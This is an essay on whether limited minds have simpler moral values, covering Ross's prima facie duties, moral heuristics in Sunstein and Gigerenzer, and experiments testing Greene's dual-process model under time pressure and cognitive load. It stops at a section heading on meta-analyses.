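# Moral Rules of Thumb, Expert Judgment and Whether Limited Minds Have Simpler Values

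## The question and the terms it needs

People make moral judgments with little time, little working memory and limited experience. Moral psychology studies how they reach those judgments, and moral philosophy studies which judgments are right and why. Both fields face the question of how these limits affect what people care about. A limited mind may end up with simple values, or it may still care about many things but use simple methods to look after them. We need some terms to tell these possibilities apart, and one small example introduces most of them.

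In *The Right and the Good*, the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) described a case in which someone has promised to meet a friend at a set time for some trivial purpose, but then finds they could help the victims of an accident by breaking the appointment. He compared three ways of deciding what to do.

One way to decide is to follow a fixed rule. Ross attributes to Kant the view that certain duties, such as keeping promises, paying debts and telling the truth, allow no exception in favour of duties like relieving distress. On this view, the person keeps the appointment. A second way is to calculate. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall held that the only duty is to produce good, so the person asks which act would produce the most good and goes to the accident. Ross preferred to weigh duties against each other. He held that a promise creates a "prima facie duty", a consideration that would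 settle the matter if nothing else of moral importance were present, and that other people's distress creates another. His full list also includes reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, self-improvement and not injuring others. The person studies the situation until one duty seems more pressing than the rest, and here that is the duty to help.

So weighing and calculating lead the person to the same choice for different reasons. Ross used a numerical example to show how the two methods differ. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good, and that doing something else would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom nobody has promised anything. Someone who calculates must break the promise, but Ross thought that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it.

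Utilitarians, who judge acts by their total results, reply that breaking a promise also damages trust, so the two totals were never that close. Ross answered by raising B's benefit to cover the damage. If keeping the promise adds *x* units of good by strengthening trust and breaking it destroys *y*, B's benefit becomes 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*, where *z* can be as small as one likes. Breaking the promise then produces *z* more units of good than keeping it, but Ross still did not believe that a tiny *z* frees anyone from a promise.

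### Values, procedures and judgments

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake, such as fairness or the welfare of others. A decision procedure is the steps a person takes to reach a judgment or choice. A judgment is the verdict on a particular case, here "go to the accident". Moore and Ross agree on the judgment but disagree about nearly everything behind it, so a single judgment is weak evidence about anybody's values.

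Philosophers defended utilitarianism with a similar distinction, between a criterion of what makes acts right and a method for deciding what to do. Critics had objected that if the right act is the one with the best consequences, people must work out every consequence of every act for everyone for all time, which is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the standard answer, that the principle is a criterion and most utilitarians do not propose it as a method. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all denied that people should run the calculation before each act. The laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers do not calculate forces before a shot. An investor who cares only about total return may still do best by buying an index fund and leaving it alone. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that a class of practical objections to the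 theory fails because critics confuse the criterion with a method.

Some consequentialists go further and recommend deciding mostly by rules. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker defends this advice and adds that act-consequentialists, who judge each act by its own results, give rules no place in the criterion of rightness. R. M. Hare built this division into his account of moral thinking. According to the London Review of Books' *Moral Thinking*, a review of Hare's book of the same name, he holds that people follow rough general principles in daily life because they must act with little time and incomplete knowledge, while a separate level of "critical thinking" justifies or corrects those principles.

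These writers were asking what makes an act right. The question here is what people in fact care about, but much the same distinction applies. Suppose Ann and Ben both keep promises without deliberating. Ann cares about promises for their own sake, while Ben cares only about welfare and has found that keeping promises serves it well. They almost always behave identically, so it takes an unusual case to tell them apart. In Ross's example, two men are dying together, alone, and one has made the other a promise. Whatever he does, public trust in promises will be unaffected. Ann would still see a reason to keep the promise for its own sake, but Ben would consider only whatever good the promised act would do in the time left.

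### Four limits

"Limited" covers several different shortages, and they do not all push in one direction.

Processing capacity is how much a mind can work out at the moment of decision. It depends on time, attention and working memory, which is the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once. Storage capacity is how many rules, cases and exceptions a person can keep in long-term memory. A third limit is the number of cases a person has learned from, since someone who has seen six broken promises has less evidence than someone who has seen six hundred. The fourth is how much people can put into words for others, which matters because children learn so much of morality from what their parents tell them.

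The psychologist Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, derives many features of human thought from a similar set of limits. People have limited time, and so limited data, since a whole life holds well under a million hours of experience. They have limited computation because each person has one brain of fixed capacity, and limited communication because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths does not list storage separately, but it deserves its own place because people can often use it to make up for limited computation.

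John Stuart Mill described that exchange in *Utilitarianism* in 1863. He was answering the complaint that people have no time before acting to calculate the effects on the general happiness. He replied that there has been ample time, "namely, the whole past duration of the human species". Sailors navigate by the sun and stars using a book of tables, the Nautical Almanack, which they don't work out at sea. They take it with them "ready calculated", and people likewise go through life with their minds already made up on the common questions of right and wrong. A sailor who is bad at arithmetic will manage with good tables, while one who has no tables but plenty of time could compute each position from astronomy.

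A shortage of processing therefore favours a large stock of specific rules, while a shortage of storage favours a few principles and a lot of reasoning from them. Anyone who claims that "tighter limits" affect values has to say whether they mean limits on processing or storage.

The limit on words affects what people can teach. A rule like "Keep your promises" is easy to pass on, but Ross's way of weighing one duty against another is very hard to pass on. Apart from a few remarks about which duties tend to be stringent, he thought that no general rules could be laid down for this weighing, and he quoted Aristotle's line that the decision rests with perception. If he was right, a person can be sensitive to more than they can teach, and the morality that one generation passes to the next in words may be simpler than what either generation cares about.

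### Three meanings of "simple"

A way of deciding can be simple in three senses. It can use few cues, where a cue is one piece of information that a decision can draw on. It can have a short description length, meaning that it can be written down briefly in a given language. Or it can need little computation. A way of deciding that is simple in one sense is often not simple in the others, though people tend to assume it is.

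The philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates the gap with a salad bar. The aim, to make the best-tasting salad, is easy to state, but ingredients interact, so a perfect taster would have to consider every combination. With 30 ingredients there are 2³⁰ − 1, or 1,073,741,823, combinations, and checking one per second would take about 34 years. A simple shortcut is to take each ingredient that tastes good by itself. This needs only 30 checks, but it can combine ingredients that taste bad together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. Both procedures have the same aim, so a bad salad is poor evidence that its maker has no taste.

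Stenseke's wider results about which problems are intractable depend on P ≠ NP, a conjecture nobody has proved. The salad example holds without that conjecture, because if the taste of one combination reveals nothing about the taste of another, any combination left unconsidered might have been the best.

"Maximise total welfare" is also short to state, but applying it in full would mean tracing the effects of every available act on everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks classic utilitarianism, the theory this phrase summarises, into eleven separate claims, including that only pleasure and pain count, that the total matters rather than the average, and that everybody's welfare has equal weight. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so anyone who states the theory in one line relies on the listener to fill in the rest.

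A long list of specific rules, by contrast, is hard to store but quick to use. Griffiths's example is the Rubik's cube. Researchers have found the shortest solution from every starting position, which is never more than 20 moves, but the solutions are stored in a gigantic lookup table with little structure to compress. Fast human solvers take around 50 moves, using a method that fits in a short booklet. In ethics, a person who had memorised what to do about promises to friends, promises to children, promises made under threat and a thousand other kinds could act almost at once.

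Deciding by rules is fast only when the rules are specific enough for the person to see at a glance which one applies. Stenseke finds that rule-based ethics can also require heavy computation, for instance when rules are very general or when following them means reasoning about what other people will do.

| Way of deciding | Cues used in one case | Length when written out | Work at the moment of decision |
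|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep a promise | One | Very short | Very little |
| Maximise total welfare | Every effect on everyone | Short, with much left unstated | Enormous |
| Look up a long list of specific rules | Those that pick out the matching rule | Very long | Little |
| Weigh duties as Ross does | Several | A short list of duties, but no written rule for their weights | Moderate |

Two of these senses, the number of cues used and the computing time taken, apply only to procedures. For values, the sense that fits is description length, meaning how much it would take to write down everything a person cares about, including how much of one thing they would give up for another.

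### Two dilemmas and two kinds of thinking

Much of the research on limits and morality uses sacrificial dilemmas, test cases in which harming one person would save several others. Two come up often, and the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed both in *The Trolley Problem* (1985), which developed a puzzle Philippa Foot had raised in 1967. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands above the track next to a very heavy man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path. The New Statesman (2025) reports that most people think it right to divert the trolley and wrong to push the man.

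Psychologists call a judgment utilitarian when it favours the option with the best total outcome, and deontological when it fits a duty, right or prohibition even though breaking it would give a better outcome. The labels describe people's answers, not their motives. Someone who would push the man off the bridge may care deeply about total welfare, or may just not be troubled by pushing him.

The pair is useful because the same number of people live and die in each case, yet most people judge the two acts differently. "Save the most lives" permits both acts and "never kill" forbids both, so no rule that short reproduces what most people say. They must be responding to at least one further cue, perhaps the physical push or the use of the man's body as a brake. As with Ann and Ben, it is unclear whether their response to that cue reflects something they value or is a side effect of how they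 decide.

Many psychologists approach that uncertainty by distinguishing two kinds of thinking. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) gives the everyday version, in which one kind is fast and effortless, like halving a hundred dollars, and the other is slower and takes effort. Evans and Stanovich (2013) draw the distinction more strictly in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. They define Type 1 processes as those that run by themselves, without needing working memory. Type 2 processes use working memory to keep a supposition separate from one's beliefs about the real world and to simulate what would follow from it. Type 1 thinking is usually fast, but speed does not define it. Evans and Stanovich also gave up the popular names "System 1" and "System 2", which wrongly suggest that the brain contains exactly two systems.

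An influential theory assigns deontological judgments to Type 1 thinking and utilitarian judgments to Type 2. De Neys disputes its assumption that quick intuition cannot produce the answer that deliberation produces, and experiments under time pressure and mental load bear on this dispute. By definition, a shortage of working memory directly impairs Type 2 thinking and leaves Type 1 thinking largely intact. A hurried person then relies on what they have already learned, which could be a single crude rule or the knowledge gained from thirty years of practice.

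### The claim under test

The claim is that tighter limits on a mind give it simpler values. This seems plausible because a mind can hardly care about a distinction that it cannot process, remember, learn or name. People in neighbouring fields already reason this way about thought in general. *Less is More* (2025), a paper on how brains cope with limited resources, treats shortages of computing time and working memory as a design principle that favours parsimony and simplicity. That proposal is about how brains handle information, and extending it to what people care about takes a further argument. The more modest claim that tighter limits give simpler procedures is easier to believe, though Mill's example of the sailors shows that even this depends on the limit and on the sense of "simple".

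Suppose someone in a great hurry thinks only "I promised", walks past the accident to meet the friend, and later has a free afternoon to think it over. If they are appalled at what they did, the victims mattered to them all along, and hurry kept that concern out of their decision procedure. If they still see nothing in the victims' distress that should have counted, and people with more time, memory or experience reliably do, there is better reason to think the limit affected their values. Evidence that limited minds have simpler values would therefore have to show that the simplicity persists after the limit is lifted, and that it varies with the limit and not just with upbringing or temperament.

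Several findings would count against the claim. People might drop their shortcuts when the stakes rise, which would suggest that they had been paying attention to what the shortcuts ignore. They might apologise or make amends to the friend they left waiting. Experts might judge in seconds and still respond to many features of a case. Finding the simplest moral views among people with the most time to reflect would seriously weaken the claim as a general law. Moore and Ross had similar time to think about ethics, but Moore arrived at one duty and Ross at seven.

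How long a limit lasts also matters. Remembering a pattern of dots for a few seconds is unlikely to change what anyone cares about, so an experiment that uses this task mostly tests procedures. A childhood with few examples, or a lifetime of teaching and learning morality in short sentences, could plausibly shape the values themselves. A procedure can also become a value over the years. Ben took up promise-keeping as a tool, and after using it for three decades he may find he would keep his word to the dying man after all.

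## How a moral shortcut works

Someone who thinks only "I promised" and walks past an accident has replaced the question of what to do, given everything at stake, with the easier question of whether they gave their word. Psychologists call this attribute substitution, a term from the work of Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick.

A person using a moral shortcut wants to judge a property that is hard to assess, the "target attribute". A related property that is easier to assess, the "heuristic attribute", comes to mind. The person judges the easier property and treats the result as an answer to the original question, usually without noticing the substitution. They may notice it on reflection, but often they never check.

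The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2013), in *Is Deontology a Heuristic?*, retells a well-known example about facts. Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many words in four pages of a novel end in "-ing", and how many have "n" as their second-to-last letter. Most people gave the higher number for "-ing". That can't be right, since every word ending in "-ing" has "n" in that position. People had based their estimates on how easily they could think of examples, and words ending in "-ing" are easier to think of.

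Sunstein thinks people do the same with moral and legal questions. He noted in 2005 that American law students who were unsure about a constitutional problem often asked what Justice Antonin Scalia thought, and then either agreed with him or took the opposite view. *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics* (Sunstein, 2005) defines moral heuristics as simple rules of thumb that generally work well but sometimes go wrong.

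To show that a rule has misfired, one needs a correct answer to compare it with. Counting letters provides one, but morality has none that everybody accepts. Sunstein tried to rely only on an assumption he called "weak consequentialism": the social consequences of a law matter to whether it is a good law, though rights and other things may matter too. The legal scholar Matthew Adler objected that this is too weak to show that a rule has misfired, because a person can agree that consequences matter and still think that desert, or a prohibition on killing, matters more. Sunstein granted that some of his examples fail unless consequences have substantial weight. His cases are therefore better evidence about which cues people use than about whether they are wrong to use them.

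### Three of Sunstein's cases

Sunstein argued that people choose punishments to match how outraged they feel. In 1993 Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov asked people to set penalties for companies whose vaccines or birth control pills had harmed someone. In one version, a higher penalty would make companies try harder to make safe products. In the other, it would make the company more likely to stop making the product, which would leave less-safe products on the market. Most people, including a group of judges, set the same penalty in both versions.

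Sunstein and his colleagues ran two experiments on whether the chance of getting caught affects how people punish. If a firm causes $1 million of harm and courts catch only half of such cases, it has to pay $2 million each time it is caught to face the full expected cost. In the first experiment, telling people how likely detection was had no effect on the punitive damages they awarded. In the second, strong majorities rejected official decisions to lower penalties because detection was likely, or to raise them because it was unlikely.

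The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offered a different explanation. Jurors know that their job is only to decide what this defendant did and deserves. They also lack the information to do more, since they can't tell from the odds of detection how much wrongdoing a higher penalty would prevent. Convicted defendants in ancient Athens brought their weeping families before the jurors, who did consider what a punishment would do to innocent people. If Anderson is right, someone who ignores deterrence when setting damages may still care about it when voting.

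In Sunstein's second case, a car company calculates that some safety precautions would cost $100 million and save four lives. It leaves them out because $25 million per life exceeds its limit of $10 million. According to the studies Sunstein cites, people tend to punish a company that reasons like this, even one that puts a high value on each life. They are more lenient towards a company that imposes a risk without any formal analysis. He suggests that they are following the rule "Do not knowingly cause a human death". The rule is excellent for daily life, but a government that approves a new highway also knows that people will die on it. Rachlinski (2008), in *Heuristics, Biases, and Philosophy*, adds that a cost-benefit analysis exposes deaths that would otherwise go unnoticed, so people who rely on one seem callous even when they are trying to minimise deaths.

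Sunstein proposed a cleaner test. Company A knows that its product will kill ten of its ten million customers. Company B knows that its product carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, and ten million people use it. Either company could remove the danger for $100 million. Both products are expected to kill ten people, but Sunstein predicted that people would punish Company A more, though he had collected no data. The philosopher Paul Weirich thought that people reason less crudely in such cases. He suggested that they object to profiting from a disregard for life and weigh this objection against the cost of safety. Sunstein replied that Weirich had no evidence for this. But harsh punishment fits either account, so we can't tell from the size of the penalty which one is true.

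The third case is parents who refuse a vaccine even though the disease is more dangerous. Sunstein's explanation is that harmful acts usually involve worse intentions than harmful omissions and make the harm more certain. A murderer wants the victim dead and typically makes sure of it, while a bystander who fails to help a drowning person may not want that person to die. Asking whether someone acted is therefore an easy substitute for harder questions about intention and likelihood. This shortcut misleads the parents, who mean well whichever way they choose and would lower the risk by vaccinating. The psychologist Christopher Anderson warned that acting often also means changing the status quo, interfering with nature or causing harm directly. Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell which of these cues people are using.

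### Following defaults and peers

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2010), in *Moral Satisficing*, agrees that simple rules guide much of moral behaviour, but he has different rules in mind and a higher opinion of them. Herbert Simon's term "satisficing" often means taking the first option that is good enough, but Gigerenzer uses it for any strategy that ignores some information and doesn't try to compute the best option. Rachlinski observes that Sunstein's shortcuts are highly specific, each suited to certain problems, whereas Gigerenzer's are general social rules that people also use when nothing moral is at stake, such as "If there is a default, do nothing about it" and "Do what the majority of your peers do".

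His main example is organ donation. In the 2003 figures he uses, about 28% of Americans and 12% of Germans were potential donors, compared with 99.9% of people in France and Austria. People in Germany and much of the United States had to opt in to become donors, while those in France and Austria were donors unless they opted out. The high figures therefore count people who never objected, which is weaker than consent, and they don't measure how many patients received organs.

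Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the gap. A Dutch campaign sent 12 million letters to a population of 16 million and had practically no effect. The effort of filling in a form doesn't seem to explain it either. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein ran an online experiment in which Americans imagined moving to a new state and then confirmed or changed their donor status, with no effort needed to change it. More than 80% ended up as donors when that was the default, and about half as many did when the default was not to be a donor. When there was no default, a large majority signed up.

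Organ donation in Denmark and Sweden is the clearest example of the point about values. In a survey, 69% of Danes and 81% of Swedes said they would be willing to donate an organ after death, but about 4% of Danes and 86% of Swedes were potential donors. A very crude procedure turned fairly similar attitudes into opposite results. The Danish register therefore doesn't show that Danes cared less about people who needed organs, although saying yes in a survey takes little commitment.

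Gigerenzer's evidence that people copy their peers is weaker. American teenagers who publicly pledged to abstain from sex before marriage were as likely to have it as those who hadn't pledged, and less likely to use contraception. He suggests that they followed their friends both when they pledged and when they broke the pledge. Ordinary weakness of will could also explain the finding.

### Why ignoring information can help

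Gigerenzer argues that a shortcut can sometimes improve accuracy as well as save effort, although people usually assume that it reduces accuracy. He gives an example from investment. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of dividing money optimally among assets, but he split his own retirement money equally. Studies comparing the two approaches found that the equal split did better, even though the optimal method used ten years of stock data. With 50 assets, the method would need about 500 years of data to outperform the equal split.

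The reason is statistical. The average squared error of a prediction has three parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far off a method is on average. Variance is how much its answers vary from one sample of data to the next. No method can remove the noise in the data. The optimal method has little bias, but its variance is large because it has to estimate many quantities from limited data. The equal split has some bias but no variance, because it estimates nothing. Which method is more accurate depends on how much data there is. Todd and Gigerenzer argue more generally in *Environments That Make Us Smart* that simple rules produce accurate decisions by exploiting the structure of the environments in which people use them.

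Someone who calculates in moral matters faces a similar problem. The expected value of an act is the sum of *p* × *x* over all its possible consequences, where *p* is the probability of a consequence and *x* is its value. The person has to guess nearly all of these numbers. Suppose that keeping a certain kind of promise is better than breaking it by 5 units of good, and that a person's estimates of this difference are right on average but follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 units. They will conclude that breaking the promise is better about 40% of the time. Someone who always keeps promises will get all of these cases right. That person will wrongly keep the promise at the accident, but if the difference there is 100 units, even a poor estimate would almost always show that breaking it is better.

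A person whose estimates of consequences are unreliable is wise to keep promises unless a lot seems to be at stake. Ross recommended something close to this because he thought promises mattered in themselves. Someone who cared only about total welfare could adopt nearly the same policy because they distrusted their own estimates.

In the investment example, unlike in moral ones, everyone agrees on what counts as success. Gigerenzer says his theory doesn't specify what people's moral goals should be, so someone must supply a goal before the theory can be used to judge whether a moral rule is accurate. In *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong*, a reply to an earlier essay by Gigerenzer, Sunstein (2008) calls it contentious to see moral problems as arithmetic problems.

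### Shortcut or value?

"Follow the default" has no moral content, so few people would mistake it for something anyone cares about. Sunstein's rules are different, because a person might well care about not causing death or not rewarding betrayal for its own sake.

Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff studied betrayal by asking people to choose between two cars at the same price. In a serious crash, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill them. Over two-thirds chose the first car, though people preferred a 1.01% risk to a 2% risk when betrayal wasn't involved. Sunstein thinks that a sensible rule against rewarding betrayal has misfired here, because an airbag is unlike a person who betrays someone's trust, such as a dishonest babysitter. Koehler and Gershoff answered that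 a safety device that kills its owner also does other harm, such as damaging people's trust in manufacturers and their sense of security. Sunstein called this circular, because those harms arise only if people already hate betrayal. Circularity would be a serious fault in the defense of a shortcut, which has to serve some other purpose, but anyone who values something for its own sake eventually has no further reasons to give for it.

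*Moral heuristics and the means/end distinction*, by the law professor Barbara Fried, contrasts moral rules with the letter-counting task, in which everybody knows that the correct count is the end and the remembered examples are only a means. When someone says that a company should never knowingly make a product that will kill ten people, we can't tell from the statement whether the rule is a means to saving lives or a principle in its own right. Fried reads Sunstein as proposing that a rule is a principle only if the person finds, on reflection, that it fits coherently with all their other principles.

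Fried thinks this test, which demands coherence, is too strict. When a child falls down a well, the public will spend millions on the rescue, but almost all of the same people would refuse to spend a tenth of that on safety measures that would save a hundred lives. They can't be trying only to save as many lives as possible. They may also care about not standing by while someone they can see is dying, and that concern would count as an error under the test. Fried adds that demanding coherence favours theories that measure everything in welfare, since a single measure makes consistency easy. Her own test is whether the person, after hard scrutiny, still holds to the rule as an end in itself. Sunstein replied that defenders of rights and duties can achieve coherence too, and that many of his cases need only a less demanding test.

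Ritov, in another commentary on Sunstein, questioned whether all his examples involve attribute substitution. People who punish by outrage probably don't realise that they are basing the penalty on it, but people who oppose "tampering with nature" hold that rule consciously and defend it. Some such rules express what she calls protected values, which people refuse to trade for anything else. Someone with a protected value against destroying species might refuse to wipe out one species to save five. In her research with Baron, people with protected values preferred inaction even though they knew that acting would do more to protect what they valued, so they can hardly have swapped one question for another without noticing.

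Sunstein answered that protected values become less absolute once researchers draw people's attention to trade-offs. This is good evidence that people exaggerate how absolute their rules are, but much weaker evidence that the rules are shortcuts. Ross, for example, thought that the duty to keep promises gives way when enough is at stake, but also that promises matter in themselves.

The psychologists David Pizarro and Eric Luis Uhlmann suggested judging people by their own standards. Many people believe that they punish to deter crime, but their judgments are driven by the severity of the crime, so by their own standards they are using a shortcut. Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked managers about an employee who had failed to mail a package on time. Liberal and conservative managers both judged the employee more harshly when the consequences were severe. When the researchers asked them to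 consider how they would have reacted to mild consequences, the liberals treated their harsher judgment as a mistake and reduced the punishment, while the conservatives thought it quite proper to punish according to results.

This approach seems to me the most promising way to sort cases, but it can give the wrong answer when people are good at defending their shortcuts.

Jonathan Haidt interviewed several hundred people about consensual, safe sex between an adult brother and sister. None of those who condemned it changed their minds when told that no child could result, and most struggled to find another reason. A rule that survives reflection may be a value, or it may be a habit that a person won't give up. Sunstein makes the same point when he says that people aren't proved right by being immune to embarrassment about their judgments.

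### Hare's two levels

Under R. M. Hare's division between everyday principles and critical thinking, a single rule can be both a shortcut and something close to a value. In *Moral Thinking*, he imagined two extremes, and real people have something of both. The "archangel" has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses, so it needs no simple principles and can work out the right answer to every case on the spot. The "prole" can't think critically at all and has to take principles from other people.

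On this view, people without these limits would not need the rules, but their underlying concern for everyone's preferences would be the same. *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents* develops a related idea, that simple rules approximate the standard of doing whatever has the best consequences, and that people may override the rules in certain precisely described circumstances.

Hare also wanted people to hold their everyday principles firmly and feel bad about breaking them, because people under pressure are liable to talk themselves into whatever suits them. If people learn to do this, they will keep promises without thinking about welfare. A parent might choose the rule of keeping promises as a shortcut and raise a child who values it for its own sake.

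Psychological evidence can't show which of them has the right view of promises. Sunstein's boldest suggestion is that all of deontology is a shortcut to good consequences, and he accepts that establishing this would take a moral argument. But whether a particular person treats a rule as a shortcut is a psychological question.

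## Moral dilemmas under time pressure and mental load

If people use duties and prohibitions as shortcuts, they should rely on them more when they are short of time or attention. The psychologist Joshua Greene developed a theory that predicts this. Researchers have tested the prediction for almost twenty years by hurrying people, distracting them or tiring them out while they judge sacrificial dilemmas.

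### Greene's prediction

Greene's dual-process model links each kind of judgment to a different kind of thinking. The thought of harming someone with one's own hands triggers a quick, automatic aversion. Working out that five deaths are worse than one takes slower, effortful thinking, which can override that aversion. On this account, most people refuse to push the man off the footbridge because the aversion is strong and few people override it. The switch case triggers little or no aversion, so most people accept the sacrifice.

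Greene's team first supported the model in 2001 with brain scans and response times. They called a dilemma "personal" if it involved serious bodily harm to particular people and the harm didn't come from deflecting an existing threat, and "impersonal" otherwise. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain regions that researchers then associated with emotion, and people took longer to approve of the harm in these dilemmas than to reject it.

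The response times turned out to be weak evidence. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) describes a reanalysis that removed a few dilemmas in which almost nobody had approved of the harm. The predicted pattern then disappeared, and people were slower on personal dilemmas whichever answer they gave. The 2001 scans had a different weakness, because they compared types of dilemma rather than types of answer. Other researchers found that six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in emotion, approved of acts like pushing the man more often than other people did. That fits the idea that emotion holds people back, but it doesn't show that approving takes effort.

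Experiments that interfere with effortful thinking test the model more directly. If the model is right, this interference should make utilitarian judgments less common, and extra time or encouragement to reflect should make them more common. The effects should be clearest in "high-conflict" personal dilemmas, which divide opinion, because these provoke a strong response that some people manage to override.

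### The early experiments

Greene and colleagues ran the best-known test in 2008, with 82 people. Each dilemma appeared on a screen one character at a time, while a stream of digits ran underneath. People under cognitive load had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. The load slowed their utilitarian answers by about three-quarters of a second on average, but it did not slow their deontological answers or change how often they gave the utilitarian answer.

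Greene's team took the delay as a sign that utilitarian judgments need the mental effort that the digit task was using up. The delay supports half of the prediction, but people made utilitarian judgments as often under load as without it. That second result matters more for the question of whether strain simplifies moral judgment.

In 2011, Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig reported that time pressure changed the verdicts themselves. In one experiment, with 67 people, they compared answers given under time pressure with answers given after a delay. In another, with 80 people, they told some participants to answer quickly and others to deliberate. In both experiments, the hurried participants gave more deontological answers to high-conflict personal dilemmas, but hurrying made no difference to impersonal ones, as Greene's model predicts. However, an experiment with 67 people split into two groups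 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, a large effect in psychology. Small experiments that do detect an effect often overestimate its size.

In 2014 experiments by Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon, killing one person would save either five people or five hundred. Memorising a complicated pattern of dots made people less willing to kill one to save five, but had no such effect on their willingness to kill one to save five hundred. Critics interpret the same results as showing that people without a heavy load treated five and five hundred alike, and that the number made a difference only under heavy load. On either interpretation, people whose working memory was busy still took account of how many lives they could save.

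### A larger test

Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, ran much larger experiments. They recruited 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States to judge four dilemmas. About half had to answer each one within 35 seconds, and the rest had to wait 35 seconds before answering.

A separate experiment split 311 Swedish students into a cognitive load group and a control group. In the first round, the load group watched a silent seven-minute video of an interview while trying not to look at words that appeared on the screen. In the second round, the load group also had to remember seven-digit numbers while judging the dilemmas, and the control group had to remember easy numbers such as 112.

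Two of the dilemmas were the switch and footbridge cases. In the fumes case, a hospital watchman can divert deadly fumes from a room with three patients into a room with one. In the lifeboat case, throwing an injured person overboard would keep the boat afloat and save everyone else. In the first version, the injured person would die whatever happened, but the researchers removed this detail for the second round of the load experiment.

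| Share giving the utilitarian answer | Time pressure | Forced delay | Cognitive load | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% | 67% | 72% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% | 9% | 11% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% | 69% | 80% |
| Lifeboat, victim will die anyway | 46% | 51% | 73% | 70% |
| Lifeboat, victim could survive | – | – | 23% | 18% |
| All dilemmas together | 48.6% | 45.3% | 46.0% | 50.7% |

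Neither overall difference was statistically significant, and the two went in opposite directions. The footbridge result is the hardest to reconcile with Greene's model, which predicts that hurried people will be less willing to push the man. They were clearly more willing. Across both experiments, 53% of men's judgments were utilitarian, compared with 44% of women's, a larger difference than either overall effect of strain.

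A defender of the model could reply that 35 seconds leaves plenty of time to think. Tinghög and colleagues did check that time pressure made people more intuitive, by having them choose between two bowls of jellybeans. The large bowl had more winning beans, but the small bowl gave a better chance of drawing one. Under time pressure 34% chose the large bowl, compared with 18% after a delay. But they ran this check in a separate session with a seven-second limit, so it doesn't show that 35 seconds is tight for a moral dilemma.

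The evidence that the memory task strained people is more direct. Everyone in the control group remembered both numbers, but only 76% of those under load did. However, the load experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.32 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

### Measuring two tendencies separately

A utilitarian answer can come from different motives, which would be a problem even in a very large experiment. Standard dilemmas also measure concern for outcomes and aversion to causing harm as opposites, since every utilitarian answer is one fewer deontological answer. But Patil et al. (2021) note that the two tendencies are independent in Greene's model, so a person can have both strongly.

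In 2013 Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski used a technique called process dissociation to measure concern for outcomes and aversion to harm separately. They added "congruent" dilemmas, in which the harmful act would do more damage than it prevents. Diverting a trolley away from one person and towards five would be an example. Both tendencies favour refusing in these dilemmas, but they favour different answers in the usual "incongruent" ones.

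The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer with probability *U*. If it doesn't, aversion to harm decides the answer with probability *D*. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

P(reject harm, congruent) = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

P(reject harm, incongruent) = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second from the first gives *U*, and rearranging the second gives *D*:

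*U* = P(reject harm, congruent) − P(reject harm, incongruent)

*D* = P(reject harm, incongruent) ÷ (1 − *U*)

Suppose someone rejects harm in 80% of congruent dilemmas and 50% of incongruent ones. Their *U* is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and their *D* is 0.50 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.71. A second person also rejects harm in 50% of incongruent dilemmas but in all congruent ones, so their *U* is 0.50 and their *D* is 1.00. The two people would score the same on standard dilemmas, even though the second has stronger tendencies of both kinds.

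Conway and Gawronski tested the effect of load on 56 students by having some of them memorise strings of characters. According to *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, load lowered *U* and also reduced the number of utilitarian answers by the ordinary count. Later studies used the same method with more people, including one load experiment with 801. A pooled analysis of twelve such studies, with 2,577 people, found a difference in *U* of 0.11 standard deviations in the direction Greene's model predicts. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.23, so the effect may be real but is small at best.

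Quinlan and Cohen object that the method leaves no room for mistakes, because it assumes that whenever concern for outcomes is at work, the person gives the answer with the better outcome. Suppose someone cares only about outcomes but presses the wrong key 10% of the time. They reject harm in 90% of congruent dilemmas and 10% of incongruent ones, so their *U* is 0.80 and their *D* is 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 0.50. The method therefore attributes to them a sizeable aversion to harm that they don't have.

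Now suppose that load makes this person more careless, and they press the wrong key 20% of the time. Their *U* falls to 0.60, while their *D* stays at 0.50. Load has only made them less accurate, but their scores match the prediction of Greene's model that load weakens concern for outcomes and leaves aversion to harm unchanged. A fall in *U* under load is therefore weak evidence for the model unless researchers can rule out carelessness.

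### Two meta-analyses

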